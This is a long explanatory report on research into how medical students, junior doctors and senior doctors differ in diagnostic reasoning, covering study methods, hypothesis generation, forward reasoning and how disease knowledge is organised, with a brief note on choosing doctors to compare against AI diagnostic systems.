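# How senior and junior doctors differ in diagnosis, and what this means for modelling expertise and testing AI

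## Rank, experience and expertise

Diagnosis means working out which disease explains a patient's complaints, examination findings and test results. Since the 1970s psychologists and medical educators have studied how doctors do it, often by giving the same cases to medical students, doctors in training and experienced doctors and comparing their answers. They first hoped to find a method of reasoning that experts had and beginners lacked, and then to teach it. Schmidt and Mamede (2020) review four decades of this work in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* and conclude that researchers found no such method. Students reason in much the same way as experienced doctors. They differ in what they know about diseases and how they have organised that knowledge in memory.

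To compare doctors by expertise, researchers must decide who counts as an expert. They often use job grade or years of practice because these are easy to look up, but neither is the same as being good at diagnosis. Diagnostic expertise is reliably accurate diagnosis in a stated field, and researchers can establish it only by measuring doctors' performance.

### The training ladder

In the United Kingdom, medical school takes four to six years, and graduates then work as doctors on a two-year foundation programme. Specialty training then takes up to eight years in hospital medicine and three in general practice, and doctors who complete it can work without supervision. The British Medical Association's patient guide, *Doctors' titles* (2025), sets out these steps. American students usually take a bachelor's degree before medical school, and *A primer on medical education in the United States*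 (Mowery, 2015) puts the route from secondary school to independent practice at 11 years or more. Much of the variation comes from residency, the American name for supervised specialty training. *Medical specialty choice* (Murphy) lists three years for internal medicine and seven for neurosurgery.

| Stage | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Medical student | Medical school, 4 to 6 years | Bachelor's degree, then medical school, usually 4 years each |
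| Junior doctor, first year | Foundation year 1 (FY1) | Intern, or postgraduate year 1 (PGY-1) |
| Junior doctor, later years | Foundation year 2, then specialty trainee or registrar | Resident, then in some fields fellow |
| Senior doctor | Consultant or general practitioner (GP) | Attending physician |

In this report, a junior doctor is a qualified doctor still in supervised training, and a senior doctor is one who has finished specialist training and practises independently. Britain officially replaced the title "junior doctor" with "resident doctor" in September 2024. According to BDI Resourcing's *NHS Doctors' Job Titles Explained*, a recruiter's guide, the BMA voted to drop "junior" as misleading because many of these doctors have worked for more than a decade. This report keeps the older term because it makes comparing countries easier.

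Some doctors fit neither description well. An American fellow has usually finished one residency and is training again in a narrower field. A British "specialty doctor" can take up a permanent post after four years of postgraduate work, only two of them in the specialty, and the BMA groups that doctor with the seniors. But a registrar in the eighth year of specialty training, ten years out of medical school, still counts as a resident. The word "expert" is also ambiguous, because it can officially describe a junior doctor. The American Academy of Family Physicians' guide *What is medical residency?* describes national milestones that run from "novice resident" to "expert resident", with the top level for trainees who exceed what their programme expects at graduation.

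### Hypotheses and differentials

*Problem Representation and Hypothesis Generation in Diagnostic Reasoning* (Joseph and Patel, 1987) uses a case adapted from a real patient in Montreal. A 63-year-old woman arrives at an emergency room after a week of growing drowsiness and breathlessness. For more than a year she has been constipated and tired all the time, and she has gained 30 pounds despite eating little. On hearing about the weight gain and constipation, one doctor considered hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid gland. This was a diagnostic hypothesis, a disease that a doctor is considering as the explanation of the findings. Patches of vitiligo, a loss of skin colour with an autoimmune cause, later suggested a more specific diagnosis, Hashimoto's thyroiditis, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid. The full answer was Hashimoto's thyroiditis with the patient close to a myxedema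 coma, the extreme stage of thyroid failure, after another doctor had prescribed potassium iodide for her throat.

The differential diagnosis is the list of diseases the doctor is still considering. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, describes a cycle in which the doctor forms a picture of the problem, uses it to decide what to find out next, revises the picture, and stops when confident enough to act.

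Measured accuracy depends heavily on whether researchers score only a doctor's first diagnosis or the whole list. Hertwig, Meier and colleagues (2013), in *Correlates of Diagnostic Accuracy in Patients with Nonspecific Complaints*, asked 112 doctors for the three most likely diagnoses in each of six emergency cases with vague symptoms such as weakness or fatigue. The correct diagnosis came first in 34% of answers and was among the three in 53%.

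### What each research method can show

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are written cases. Every doctor sees the same information, so nobody scores badly for having had sicker or more unusual patients, an advantage that *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries* stresses. But a vignette usually includes the patient's answers to the right questions and the examination findings. Vignettes like this can show how a doctor interprets findings, but not whether that doctor would have obtained them.

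Standardised patients, who are trained actors, fill some of that gap. In the version that *Quality of care* describes, they visit a clinic unannounced with a rehearsed complaint and afterwards record what the clinician did. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, clinicians in rural China who saw an actor playing a patient with diabetes covered about 5 of 29 recommended questions and examinations, yet about 80% of them named diabetes. A vignette that supplied the findings would not have shown how little they asked or examined. But actors are expensive, and they cannot fake an enlarged thyroid or a slow reflex, so they cannot be used for the Montreal case or many others.

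*Vignette Research Methodology* cites work by Peabody and colleagues in which vignettes matched results from standardised patients (actors playing patients) more closely than chart review did, though that doesn't mean the match was close. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* reports a pilot in seven Chinese provinces in which clinicians saw an actor and, at least a week later, a computer-simulated patient with the same condition. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two scores was 0.37 for history taking and 0.27 for physical examination, and there was none for choice of tests. These figures are rough because only 146 of 720 visits yielded a matched pair, but they give little reason to treat a score on a simulated case as a measure of what a clinician does at work.

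Chart review is the only one of these methods that can connect a diagnosis with what later happened to the patient, because it uses real patients' records. It also has more sources of error than the others. The records contain only what doctors wrote down, and senior doctors may get the harder patients. Researchers also have to establish a reference diagnosis, the answer they treat as correct. Hertwig and colleagues had two experienced physicians decide it for each case from hospital reports and 30 days of follow-up.

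Researchers ask doctors to think aloud so that they can follow hypotheses as they form. Joseph and Patel presented the thyroid case to four endocrinologists (specialists in hormones and glands) and five cardiologists in 25 segments of a sentence or two each, and recorded their comments. They reported that the endocrinologists had produced every part of the diagnosis by about the seventh segment and then mainly confirmed it, while the cardiologists kept adding new hypotheses. In *Diagnostic Reasoning of High- and Low-Domain Knowledge Clinicians*, Elstein, Kleinmuntz and colleagues recoded eight of the nine transcripts using their own rules. All eight doctors had named hypothyroidism and myxedema, and two endocrinologists and two cardiologists had named Hashimoto's. Elstein and colleagues confirmed that the endocrinologists linked findings to diagnoses more often, but found no meaningful difference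 between the groups in accuracy or in the number of hypotheses considered.

That result is a problem for the method. Transcripts take so much work that samples stay tiny, and part of a reported difference between groups can disappear when another team applies its own coding scheme. Doctors also cannot report what they are not aware of, which according to Gruppen includes much pattern recognition.

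### Four properties that tend to travel together

In *Problem Solving in the Clinical Interview* (Kaufman and Patel, 1991), endocrinologists, residents and medical students interviewed a real patient with an endocrine disorder. The endocrinologists drew out the significant findings more efficiently and diagnosed the case correctly. They presumably also held a higher rank than the residents, had practised for longer and had seen far more endocrine patients, so the result cannot show which of these differences produced the apparent effect of expertise.

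Rank, years in practice, number of relevant cases and demonstrated accuracy are separate properties. Rank is a doctor's position on the career ladder, and shows whether they have completed training and may practise alone. The number of relevant cases is how many patients the doctor has seen who had the disease in question or something easily mistaken for it. Demonstrated accuracy is the share of diagnoses the doctor gets right on a stated set of cases. Only accuracy measures expertise directly, and it has to be measured over a fair number of cases because, as Gruppen notes, success on one clinical problem is a poor predictor of success on another.

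Hayashino, Fukuhara and colleagues (2006), in *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen*, separated the effect of the number of patients seen from that of years since graduation. They gave 263 doctors training in internal medicine at 11 Japanese hospitals five vignettes each and asked how many patients they had seen. Scores, which covered treatment as well as diagnosis, rose steeply over the first 100 to 200 patients and then levelled off. Once the analysis accounted for the number of patients, years since graduation had no additional association with scores. This is decent evidence that the number of patients seen matters more than time since graduation at the start of a career. It is not evidence about later decades, since 86% of the participants were in their first or second year of training.

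The share of a trainee's patients who had diseases like those in the vignettes made no difference to the score, which weakens the case for counting only relevant cases. Hayashino and colleagues suggest that general skills such as history taking carry over from one disease to another. Alternatively, the counts may have been too crude, since they were the trainees' own estimates and ranged from 10 to 11,400.

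### Hard examples

A cardiologist with 25 years' experience who meets the woman from Montreal has the highest rank but may have seen few relevant cases. Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues (2002), in *The robustness of medical expertise*, gave heart and lung cases to cardiologists and pulmonologists, and both groups were faster and more accurate in their own specialty. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, gave 32 board-certified doctors from four subspecialties four cases each and found that they tended to interpret cases from other fields in terms of their own. A cardiologist might well read the breathlessness, the slow pulse and the fluid around the lungs as heart disease. However, all the cardiologists whose transcripts Elstein and colleagues recoded got as far as hypothyroidism, a common disease that every medical student learns. So 25 years'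 experience is not enough to tell whether this doctor is an expert on the case. One would have to look at how cardiologists do on endocrine cases, preferably on more than one.

A final-year trainee who has just seen fifty patients with a disease is probably more likely to recognise the next case than a senior generalist who last saw one ten years ago. Rotas regularly produce such trainees. *Overspecialized and undertrained?* tracked what medical students met on the wards of a university hospital, and on cardiology wards 89% of the main diagnoses were cardiac. The trainee's advantage is much less clear when the patient has something that merely resembles the disease, because the disease comes so readily to the trainee's mind and the generalist may have seen more of the alternatives. A test made up only of patients who have the disease would not reveal this, and part of the trainee's high score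 might come from a readiness to give that diagnosis to everyone rather than from expertise.

In Britain, "professor" is an academic title at the top of a separate ladder that starts with the academic clinical fellow, and the BMA notes that doctors of any clinical grade can do academic work. Professors normally hold a clinical contract as well, but it can involve very little time on the wards, so a professor who qualified thirty years ago may have only a few years' worth of experience with patients. A professor may know the research on a disease better than any colleague, but we would need to test whether that knowledge leads to accurate diagnosis. The title is poor evidence of whether a professor diagnoses accurately.

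Doctors learn little from seeing many patients if they don't find out how those patients fared. Scott and Campbell (2018), in *The gaps in specialists’ diagnoses*, point out that doctors who discover a colleague's mistake seldom tell the colleague. A doctor can therefore gain years of experience while repeating the same error.

### Different people at different stages

Studies of diagnostic skill more often test younger and older doctors at about the same time (a cross-sectional design) than follow the same doctors through their careers. The two groups therefore differ in more than experience. The older doctors trained in another period, with other textbooks and other tests, and any resulting differences are called cohort effects. They are also the ones who passed the examinations, stayed in the job and agreed to take part, and differences that arise this way are called selection effects.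 Selection can make experience look more beneficial than it is, since weaker trainees may never become consultants. It can also distort comparisons among trainees. In the Japanese study, trainees at one type of hospital scored 8 points higher than those at the other, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, but Hayashino and colleagues acknowledge that the better hospitals may simply attract better students.

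Hertwig and colleagues tested 112 doctors on six emergency cases from Basel, Switzerland, and found that those with more clinical experience tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), as did older doctors (−0.29). This may partly reflect differences in specialty rather than a decline in skill. All the cases came from an emergency department, but 26 of the doctors were family practitioners, who averaged 55 years of age, compared with 37 for the emergency physicians and hospital internists. The family practitioners listed the right diagnosis in 2.6 of the six cases on average, compared with 3.4 for the hospital doctors.

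The published figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the correlation this difference could produce by itself. Being a family practitioner correlates at about 0.73 with age and about −0.30 with accuracy. If age made no difference among doctors of the same type, age and accuracy would still correlate at about −0.22 (the product of those two figures) across the whole sample, which is most of the −0.29. A small real decline with age could account for the rest. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that such a decline might arise because doctors don't update their illness scripts, the mental outlines of diseases that they build up in training. They also say the gap between specialties might have been quite different if the cases had come from family practice.

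Choosing which doctors to compare with an AI system raises the same problem. *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares two AI systems with clinical experts on aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Both systems answered all eight diagnostic questions correctly. So did the radiologists, whose pooled score was 24 out of 24. The cardiovascular surgeons missed one, and the emergency medicine specialists scored lowest. On these few questions, whether AI outperformed specialist doctors or only matched them depended on the specialty.

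Researchers therefore have to decide which of the four properties a model of diagnostic expertise should represent, and which the doctors in a test of AI should be chosen for. A model based on rank puts the cardiologist with 25 years of experience above the final-year trainee for every disease, whereas one based on relevant cases can place the trainee higher for some diseases. Demonstrated accuracy is the closest of the four to what people mean by expertise, but it is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to test the doctors on enough cases from the same field before comparing them with anything else.

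## How doctors form their first diagnostic hypotheses

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada began observing doctors and medical students as they interviewed standardised patients, to learn how good diagnosticians get from a complaint to a diagnosis. Both groups concluded that a doctor thinks of a few possible diseases within minutes and uses them to decide what to ask and examine next. Psychologists call this the hypothetico-deductive account. Barrows and Tamblyn (1980), in *Problem-Based Learning*, compare it to the way scientists propose an explanation, work out what else should be true if it is right, and then check.

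### From the first cue to a revised list

Suppose a 55-year-old man tells his doctor that both his legs have been swelling for three weeks. His age, the complaint and its duration are the first cues. They make the doctor think of heart failure, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and nephrotic syndrome, in which damaged kidneys leak protein into the urine.

Each disease predicts other findings. If the man's heart is failing, he probably gets breathless when he lies flat, and the veins in his neck may stand out. Cirrhosis often brings fluid in the abdomen, and many patients have a history of heavy drinking. Nephrotic syndrome tends to make urine frothy. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) describes diagnosis on this account as a guided search for such findings. The man sleeps flat without trouble, his neck veins look normal, he hardly drinks,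 and he has noticed froth in the toilet. The doctor now puts nephrotic syndrome first and tests the urine, which contains a lot of protein. Something must have damaged the kidneys, so the doctor considers new hypotheses, such as diabetes. The list can also grow by accident, for example if the man mentions that he recently started amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that often makes ankles swell.

A doctor could instead ask every patient the same long series of questions and consider diagnoses only at the end. Many teachers still reward this thoroughness, according to *Beyond Clinical Experience* (Nendaz, Gut and colleagues, 2006).

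The account doesn't explain how a doctor comes up with the three candidate diseases. A student who has never heard of nephrotic syndrome can follow every step correctly for heart failure and cirrhosis and still misdiagnose this patient.

### The same method, with better hypotheses

Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka published the Michigan findings in their 1978 book, *Medical Problem Solving*. The Michigan group asked participants to think aloud. The McMaster group showed its participants a video of their own consultation afterwards and asked what they had been thinking at each point, a technique called stimulated recall. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reports that participants in both projects had several hypotheses within a few minutes, whatever their level of training. According to a University of Oxford lecture (2013) on what appears to be the Michigan study, every doctor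 had three to five hypotheses in mind within seconds or minutes. The researchers could not tell experts from other physicians on these measures.

According to Norman, the experts' hypotheses were "not more, not quicker, but better", and the accuracy of the early ones strongly predicted the final conclusion. Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues add in *LCS: The Role and Development of Medical Knowledge in Diagnostic Expertise* that the Michigan group's experts interpreted patients' findings more accurately in light of the diseases they were considering. Both projects also found that success on one case was only weakly related to success on the next, which is hard to explain if diagnosis is a general skill.

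Most early studies were of subspecialists, who might reason differently from other doctors. Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) therefore randomly selected 18 family physicians and 19 general internists for *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, and sent standardised patients with one of four problems to their practices. Across 62 consultations, the doctors consistently formed several hypotheses early and used them to guide their questions, rather than working through a routine inquiry first. Their approach varied little from one problem to another. Doctors who thought of accurate hypotheses promptly tended to reach accurate diagnoses. All 37 participants were practising doctors, so the study cannot show whether students reason the same way.

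*Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (Neufeld, Norman and colleagues, 1981) observed randomly chosen students from three classes with a standardised patient and compared them with a group of doctors. It also followed 22 students with yearly observations, from before their clinical placements until their first year after graduation. Diagnosis and management improved with training, but most measures of the reasoning process did not change. The only process measure related to both training and results was a score for the content of the hypotheses, meaning which diseases the participant had thought of. Neufeld and colleagues concluded that the reasoning process stays roughly constant from entry to medical school to practice.

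Following the same students avoids cohort effects, but the yearly observations stop at the first postgraduate year, so the claim about practising doctors depends on the separate comparison group. The researchers also worked at McMaster, a school that taught medicine through patient problems. If the participants were McMaster's own students, they may have learned to think in hypotheses sooner than students elsewhere.

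Howard Barrows had formed a different impression a few years earlier, when he and Kara Bennett studied neurologists, residents and students. He recalls in *Problem-Based Learning* that most of the students and residents "did not seem to think at all". Some collected information by ritual and tried to add it up afterwards. Others seized on a diagnosis because of one symptom and never considered an alternative. Elstein and Schwarz likewise write that some novices have trouble moving from collecting data to considering possibilities. *Expert/Novice differences in Diagnostic Medical Cognition* (Cuthbert, duBoulay and colleagues, 1999) describes a 1993 study by Arocha, Patel and Patel in which the least experienced students took up one hypothesis at a time and tended to keep it despite contrary evidence, while more advanced students weighed several together. The claim of a shared method is therefore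 better supported for advanced students and doctors than for beginners.

### What counting hypotheses can and cannot reveal

One objection to the early studies is that they mostly measured how many hypotheses people formed and how soon they formed the first one. These are easy to measure, but they don't show how good the hypotheses were. Feltovich and colleagues' chapter cites chess studies in which experts and novices did not differ in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they searched, even though experts play better. Similarly, finding that students and senior doctors form the same number of hypotheses is weak evidence that they reason alike.

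A difference in the number of hypotheses is also hard to interpret. *The characteristics of early diagnostic hypotheses generated by physicians (experts) and students (novices)* (Sisson, Donnelly and colleagues, 1991) reports a study from 1988 and 1989 in which 32 practising physicians and 39 third-year medical students received the opening facts of three cases: the main complaint, how long it had lasted and basic details about the patient. The students produced more hypotheses than the physicians, and more specific ones. For a cough, a student might write "pneumococcal pneumonia" where a physician writes "chest infection". Both groups covered the same number of broad disease categories. Sisson and colleagues had predicted the difference in specificity, and they worry that a very specific guess based on so little information may lead to premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis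 too early. The worry is reasonable, but they analysed only the number, specificity and breadth of the hypotheses, not their accuracy, so they could not show that the physicians' less specific lists were better.

*The diagnostic process in primary care* (1987) compared general internists with family physicians. The internists performed better, produced more hypotheses and more specific ones, and considered diseases close to the final diagnosis sooner. The amount of information participants had probably explains much of the conflict with Sisson's findings. The internists were responding to a case as it unfolded, whereas Sisson's participants had little more than a complaint, which may justify only a broad category. However, *Comparison of diagnostic methods* (1980) describes a McMaster study of 20 family physicians and 20 internists that found no difference in the number or type of their hypotheses.

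Nendaz and colleagues measured both quantity and quality. In Geneva, six experienced internists, six second-year residents and six senior medical students each saw, with no time limit, a standardised patient with seven common complaints, including cough, headache and swollen legs. Immediately after each consultation, they listened to a recording and explained why they had asked each question.

| Average per case | Internists | Residents | Students |
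|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 15.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes | 21.4 minutes |
| Hypotheses considered | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Relevance of hypotheses (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Findings gathered before the eventual diagnosis first came up | 9.8 | 24 | 23 |
| Cases diagnosed correctly | 81% | 45% | 36% |

The number of hypotheses did not differ significantly between the groups. It is much higher than three to five because it counts everything a participant considered during the consultation, not just what they had in mind at one moment. The internists had more relevant hypotheses, took less time, and diagnosed about twice as many cases correctly. This looks like very direct evidence that senior doctors have better hypotheses.

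However, the relevance score is partly circular. Nendaz and colleagues scored a hypothesis by how many of the internists with the correct diagnosis had also considered it. This rewards thinking like the internists, so they were bound to score well. The two bottom rows of the table do not have this problem and are the stronger evidence. They also qualify the finding that experts are no quicker. Earlier researchers had timed the first hypotheses of any kind, which everyone forms quickly, but the internists reached the diagnosis they were looking for after less than half as many findings as the residents.

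Nendaz and colleagues invited ten internists who did a lot of teaching, and six agreed, so these were not a random sample of senior doctors. With only six people per group, the gap between residents and students (45% against 36%) could easily be due to chance. Still, qualified doctors in their second year of specialty training did surprisingly little better than students. Nendaz and colleagues suggest that having seen similar cases may matter more than years of practice, although they did not count the cases their participants had seen.

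Rank is even less informative when all the doctors are senior. In the thyroid case from Montreal, Joseph and Patel found that endocrinologists and cardiologists identified the important findings equally well, but the cardiologists had trouble eliminating alternative diagnoses. A doctor can suggest a disease just by knowing that it can cause tiredness and weight gain, but has to know how it differs from another disease to rule one of them out. Specialists may have learned to store such competing diseases together. The evidence of difficulty with elimination is only suggestive, because the recoded transcripts showed no meaningful difference in accuracy.

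Cuthbert and colleagues also describe a 1998 study by Raufaste, Eyrolle and Marine, who asked radiologists at several levels to diagnose two difficult chest X-rays. The hypotheses of ordinary experts were no more pertinent than those of less experienced radiologists. Only the top specialists did better. Raufaste and colleagues attributed this to the specialists' research and their habit of working on unusual cases, but two X-rays are weak evidence for that explanation.

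### Whether an early correct hypothesis causes success

Doctors often think of the right disease early in a consultation. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care consultations. The doctor produced the correct hypothesis from the main complaint alone in 78% of them, and from the history in another 16%. Physical examination and urgent laboratory tests mostly ruled out alternatives. Many complaints in primary care are common and have common causes, so the 78% figure would presumably be lower on a ward for rare diseases.

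In the Geneva study, participants who raised the correct disease within their first ten questions had about 24 times the odds of a correct final diagnosis, after Nendaz and colleagues adjusted for experience. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 222, so the direction of the association is much clearer than its size. Part of the association is unavoidable, because nobody can diagnose a disease without first thinking of it. Case difficulty could also explain part of it, since easy cases tend to produce both an early correct hypothesis and a correct diagnosis, and the number of findings participants needed before they raised the diagnosis varied significantly between cases.

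An experiment can change when people form hypotheses without changing what they know. In *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization on Certain Aspects of Medical Problem Solving*, Sprafka (1973) gave three written patient problems to 30 students about to enter their fourth year. She told some to form hypotheses early, told others to withhold judgement until the end, and gave the rest no instruction. Neither the timing nor the number of hypotheses made much difference. In another Michigan State dissertation from the same year, Gordon studied 32 advanced students and found no significant relationship between the scope of their early hypotheses and the accuracy or cost of their diagnoses. Students who obtained more of the critical findings were more accurate but also incurred higher costs.

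Both samples are small and contain only students, who may not know enough to benefit from guessing early. Even so, the experiment suggests that telling people to guess sooner will not make them diagnose like senior doctors. Doctors who think of the correct diagnosis early probably do so mostly because they already know the disease and recognise it. Considering more possibilities may help a little. In Geneva, each additional hypothesis was associated with about 8% higher odds of success among participants of similar experience. Nendaz and colleagues think a wide search is particularly useful to younger doctors, who are less likely to think of the answer immediately.

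### Reasoning forward from the findings

Patel and Groen challenged the idea of a shared method in 1986. They argued that successful diagnosticians differ from others in the direction of their reasoning. In forward reasoning, a doctor goes from findings to a diagnosis. For example, the man has swollen legs and a lot of protein in his urine, so he has nephrotic syndrome. In backward reasoning, the doctor goes from a hypothesis to findings. For example, if this were heart failure, the neck veins should stand out, so the doctor checks them. The hypothetico-deductive account largely describes backward reasoning.

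Cuthbert and colleagues describe these experiments as having participants read a written case for a fixed time, hand it back, recall what they can and then give a diagnosis. Patel and Groen used a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. Participants who diagnosed it correctly gave purely forward explanations, while those who got it wrong tended to mix forward and backward reasoning. In 1990, Patel, Groen and Arocha gave cardiologists and endocrinologists cases inside and outside their own specialties. Accurate diagnoses, which usually came from the relevant specialists, were again associated with forward explanations of the main problem, but the specialists often added one or two backward steps to account for the remaining findings.

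Forward reasoning should go with knowledge because it has no built-in check. A doctor who goes straight from swelling to heart failure will be wrong whenever the swelling has another cause, unless they know enough to notice what doesn't fit. Backward reasoning is slower but safer for someone who knows less, because it forces them to test their hypothesis. On this view, a student who copied the expert's direct route would do worse.

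Whether experts use a different method is much less certain. A case of endocarditis may simply be easy for the people who diagnose it correctly. Elstein and Schwarz argue that doctors recognise easy cases by their pattern and test hypotheses systematically in difficult ones, and that the difficulty of a case depends on what the doctor knows. On this view, a cardiologist would reason forward about a typical heart infection and backward about an obscure hormonal disease, while a student would find both hard. The specialists' backward steps match this explanation well, because even in their own field they went back to testing hypotheses when a finding did not fit.

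The way researchers obtained the explanations is also a problem. Someone who has already worked out the diagnosis can arrange the findings so that they lead to it, however they reached it. Someone who is still unsure will keep testing possible diseases against the findings. Forward explanations could therefore be a result of accurate diagnosis rather than its cause. Printed cases also remove much of the need for backward reasoning, which doctors use in a consultation to choose the next question. In a discussion of teaching with vignettes, Nendaz notes that skill at gathering information correlates only weakly with skill at interpreting it.

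Nendaz and colleagues watched senior internists question a standardised patient and recorded an average of 14 hypotheses per case, even though the complaints were common. That is hard to reconcile with purely forward reasoning. However, the method may have inflated the number, because the doctors were asked to state the purpose of every question, which encouraged them to supply a hypothesis for each.

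Brush, Sherbino and Norman, in *How Expert Clinicians Intuitively Recognize a Medical Diagnosis*, combine the two accounts. Experts produce their first hypotheses by intuition, then use analysis to verify or reject each one. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. How much a doctor tests a hypothesis probably depends on how well the patient matches something the doctor knows. The combined account also makes it unlikely that experts use a method that novices don't. Norman cites a study in which both groups used hypothesis testing, pattern recognition and branching decision schemes that start from the patient's complaint. In both groups, pattern recognition and the decision schemes were associated with greater accuracy than hypothesis testing, as one would expect if people turn to testing when they do not recognise the case.

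## How knowledge of diseases changes with experience

To recognise a disease, a doctor must compare the patient with something already in memory. To study what doctors hold in memory, Feltovich and colleagues gave 12 people at the University of Minnesota four written cases of children born with heart defects. Four participants were medical students who had just finished six weeks of paediatric cardiology and had each looked after 25 to 30 such patients. Four were trainees, either residents in general paediatrics or new cardiology fellows, who had looked after about 150. The four experts were two fourth-year fellows, with about 400 patients each, and two faculty members who had practised for over 20 years and estimated their totals at 5,000 to 10,000.

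Participants read each case aloud and said what they were thinking as they went. The findings came in a fixed order, from the history through the physical examination and chest X-ray to the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In some cases, early findings strongly suggested the wrong disease and later findings contradicted it, which showed what participants did when their first idea failed. Feltovich and colleagues listed beforehand the diseases doctors most easily confuse with the right answer, and noted when each participant mentioned them.

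### A missing click and an imprecise rule

The boy in the first case had aortic stenosis, a narrowing that obstructs the blood leaving the heart for the rest of the body. The narrowing is usually at the aortic valve, but his was just below it. Participants first read that the examining doctor had felt a vibration on his chest, which suggests aortic stenosis. The valve form comes to mind most easily because it is the most common and gets the most space in textbooks. Participants then read that there was no ejection click. A narrowed valve usually clicks as it opens, so the missing click was strong evidence against the valve form.

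Both faculty members and two trainees made the correct diagnosis. The other eight participants diagnosed a narrowed valve, and six of them never mentioned a narrowing below it. When Feltovich and colleagues interviewed these six afterwards, all of them could describe the disease, but they had not thought of it during the case. Feltovich and colleagues infer that the six had stored the forms of aortic stenosis separately, whereas the faculty members had linked them, so that thinking of one form reminded them of the others.

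Two students made the factual mistake of taking the missing click as evidence for a narrowed valve. Another student and a trainee made a subtler mistake. They saw that the missing click was odd, but they seem to have believed that a narrowed valve widens the aorta, which then makes the click. When the X-ray showed a prominent aorta, they felt they had the more important evidence and stopped worrying about the click. But a narrowed valve causes the click and the widening separately, so finding one does not explain the absence of the other. Feltovich and colleagues traced this error to the students' introductory textbook, which stated or at least strongly implied the wrong chain of causes.

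The two faculty members reached the right answer in different ways. One named all three forms of aortic stenosis (at, below and above the valve) on reading about the vibration, and compared them from then on. The other assumed the valve itself was narrowed "until proved otherwise" and turned to the alternatives as soon as the missing click contradicted this. Feltovich and colleagues call the first approach precaution and the second extraction. Extraction takes less effort, but it only works if the doctor knows exactly which findings rule out the assumed disease, as the missing click did here.

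In the second case, all the veins from a child's lungs drained into the wrong side of the heart. The heart sounds suggested a common defect, a hole between the two upper chambers, but the child's skin was slightly blue, which a hole alone would not explain. Students learn to sort heart defects by whether they turn a child blue, which separates the right answer from the diseases it most resembles. Four participants diagnosed a partial version of the defect, in which only some of the veins are misplaced, and three of them never mentioned the complete version. Feltovich and colleagues think the faculty members also grouped together diseases that send too much blood through the right side of the heart, which include all the candidates.

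The third case was a straightforward example of a common defect, and everyone diagnosed it correctly. The faculty member who used precaution considered all five conditions on the prepared list, while the one who used extraction mentioned only the correct one, as a student might. From a transcript like this, a reader cannot tell an expert who could consider other diagnoses if needed from a beginner who has no others in mind. The evidence for extraction therefore comes mainly from the first two cases, where the same doctor considered more diagnoses when a finding contradicted the first idea.

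The last patient was a four-day-old baby with pulmonary atresia, in which the valve leading to the lungs is shut. The main alternative diagnosis was tricuspid atresia, in which the valve between the two right-hand chambers is shut. The textbook rule for telling them apart uses the electrical axis, the overall direction of the heart's electrical activity on the ECG. An axis abnormally far to the left suggests tricuspid atresia, and a normal axis suggests pulmonary atresia. The baby's axis was +50 degrees, which technically counts as leftward at that age, so a doctor following the rule would diagnose tricuspid atresia, as three of the four trainees did. The experts thought +50 was not far enough left to suggest tricuspid atresia and said they would want a value around zero or below. They had probably learned this cutoff by seeing many babies with each disease. Three of the four experts got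 the case right, but one faculty member chose a third disease despite having considered all the main candidates.

| Correct final diagnoses | Students (4) | Trainees (4) | Fourth-year fellows (2) | Faculty (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing below the aortic valve | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Misplaced lung veins | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Straightforward common defect | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Pulmonary atresia | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
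| Total | 5 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The fellows did no better than the trainees, despite having seen more than twice as many patients, while the faculty members got almost everything right. On the three harder cases, the trainees made 5 correct diagnoses out of 12, the fellows 2 out of 6 and the faculty 5 out of 6. Grouping the fellows and faculty as "experts" is not very informative, because the label covers both doctors who had seen 400 patients and doctors who had seen 5,000. Together, the four made 11 correct diagnoses out of 16, which looks like a modest improvement on the trainees' 9 and hides the difference between fellows and faculty.

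With only twelve participants, the study can't reliably estimate the size of any of these differences. One more correct answer would have moved the fellows from 50% to 63%. The measure of which diseases people considered is also somewhat circular, because the list of likely confusions was drawn up by a paediatric cardiologist on the research team who taught at the same university as the two faculty members. The team did check the list against a standard reference work. The final diagnoses don't have this problem. The specific errors are the most useful part of the study, because they show several ways someone can know a disease and still fail to diagnose it.

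### From causal chains to illness scripts

These results mostly suggest that experts have the same kind of knowledge as students, but more of it, with finer detail and better connections. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine*, argue for a bigger change, in which people at different stages of a medical career use different kinds of knowledge to make a diagnosis.

Medical students begin by building causal networks. When a young drug user has a heart infection, for example, a student works out that a dirty needle carried bacteria into the blood, that the bacteria settled on the aortic valve and damaged it so that it leaks, and that the body's response to the infection causes the fever and chills. This takes time, because the student has to explain each finding separately.

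After seeing a few similar patients, the student starts to take shortcuts. The concept "sepsis", for example, comes to stand for much of the chain from bacteria in the blood to fever, chills and a racing pulse. Schmidt and Boshuizen call this encapsulated knowledge, meaning detailed causal knowledge summarised under one clinical concept. The doctor can still recall the details but doesn't need them for an ordinary case.

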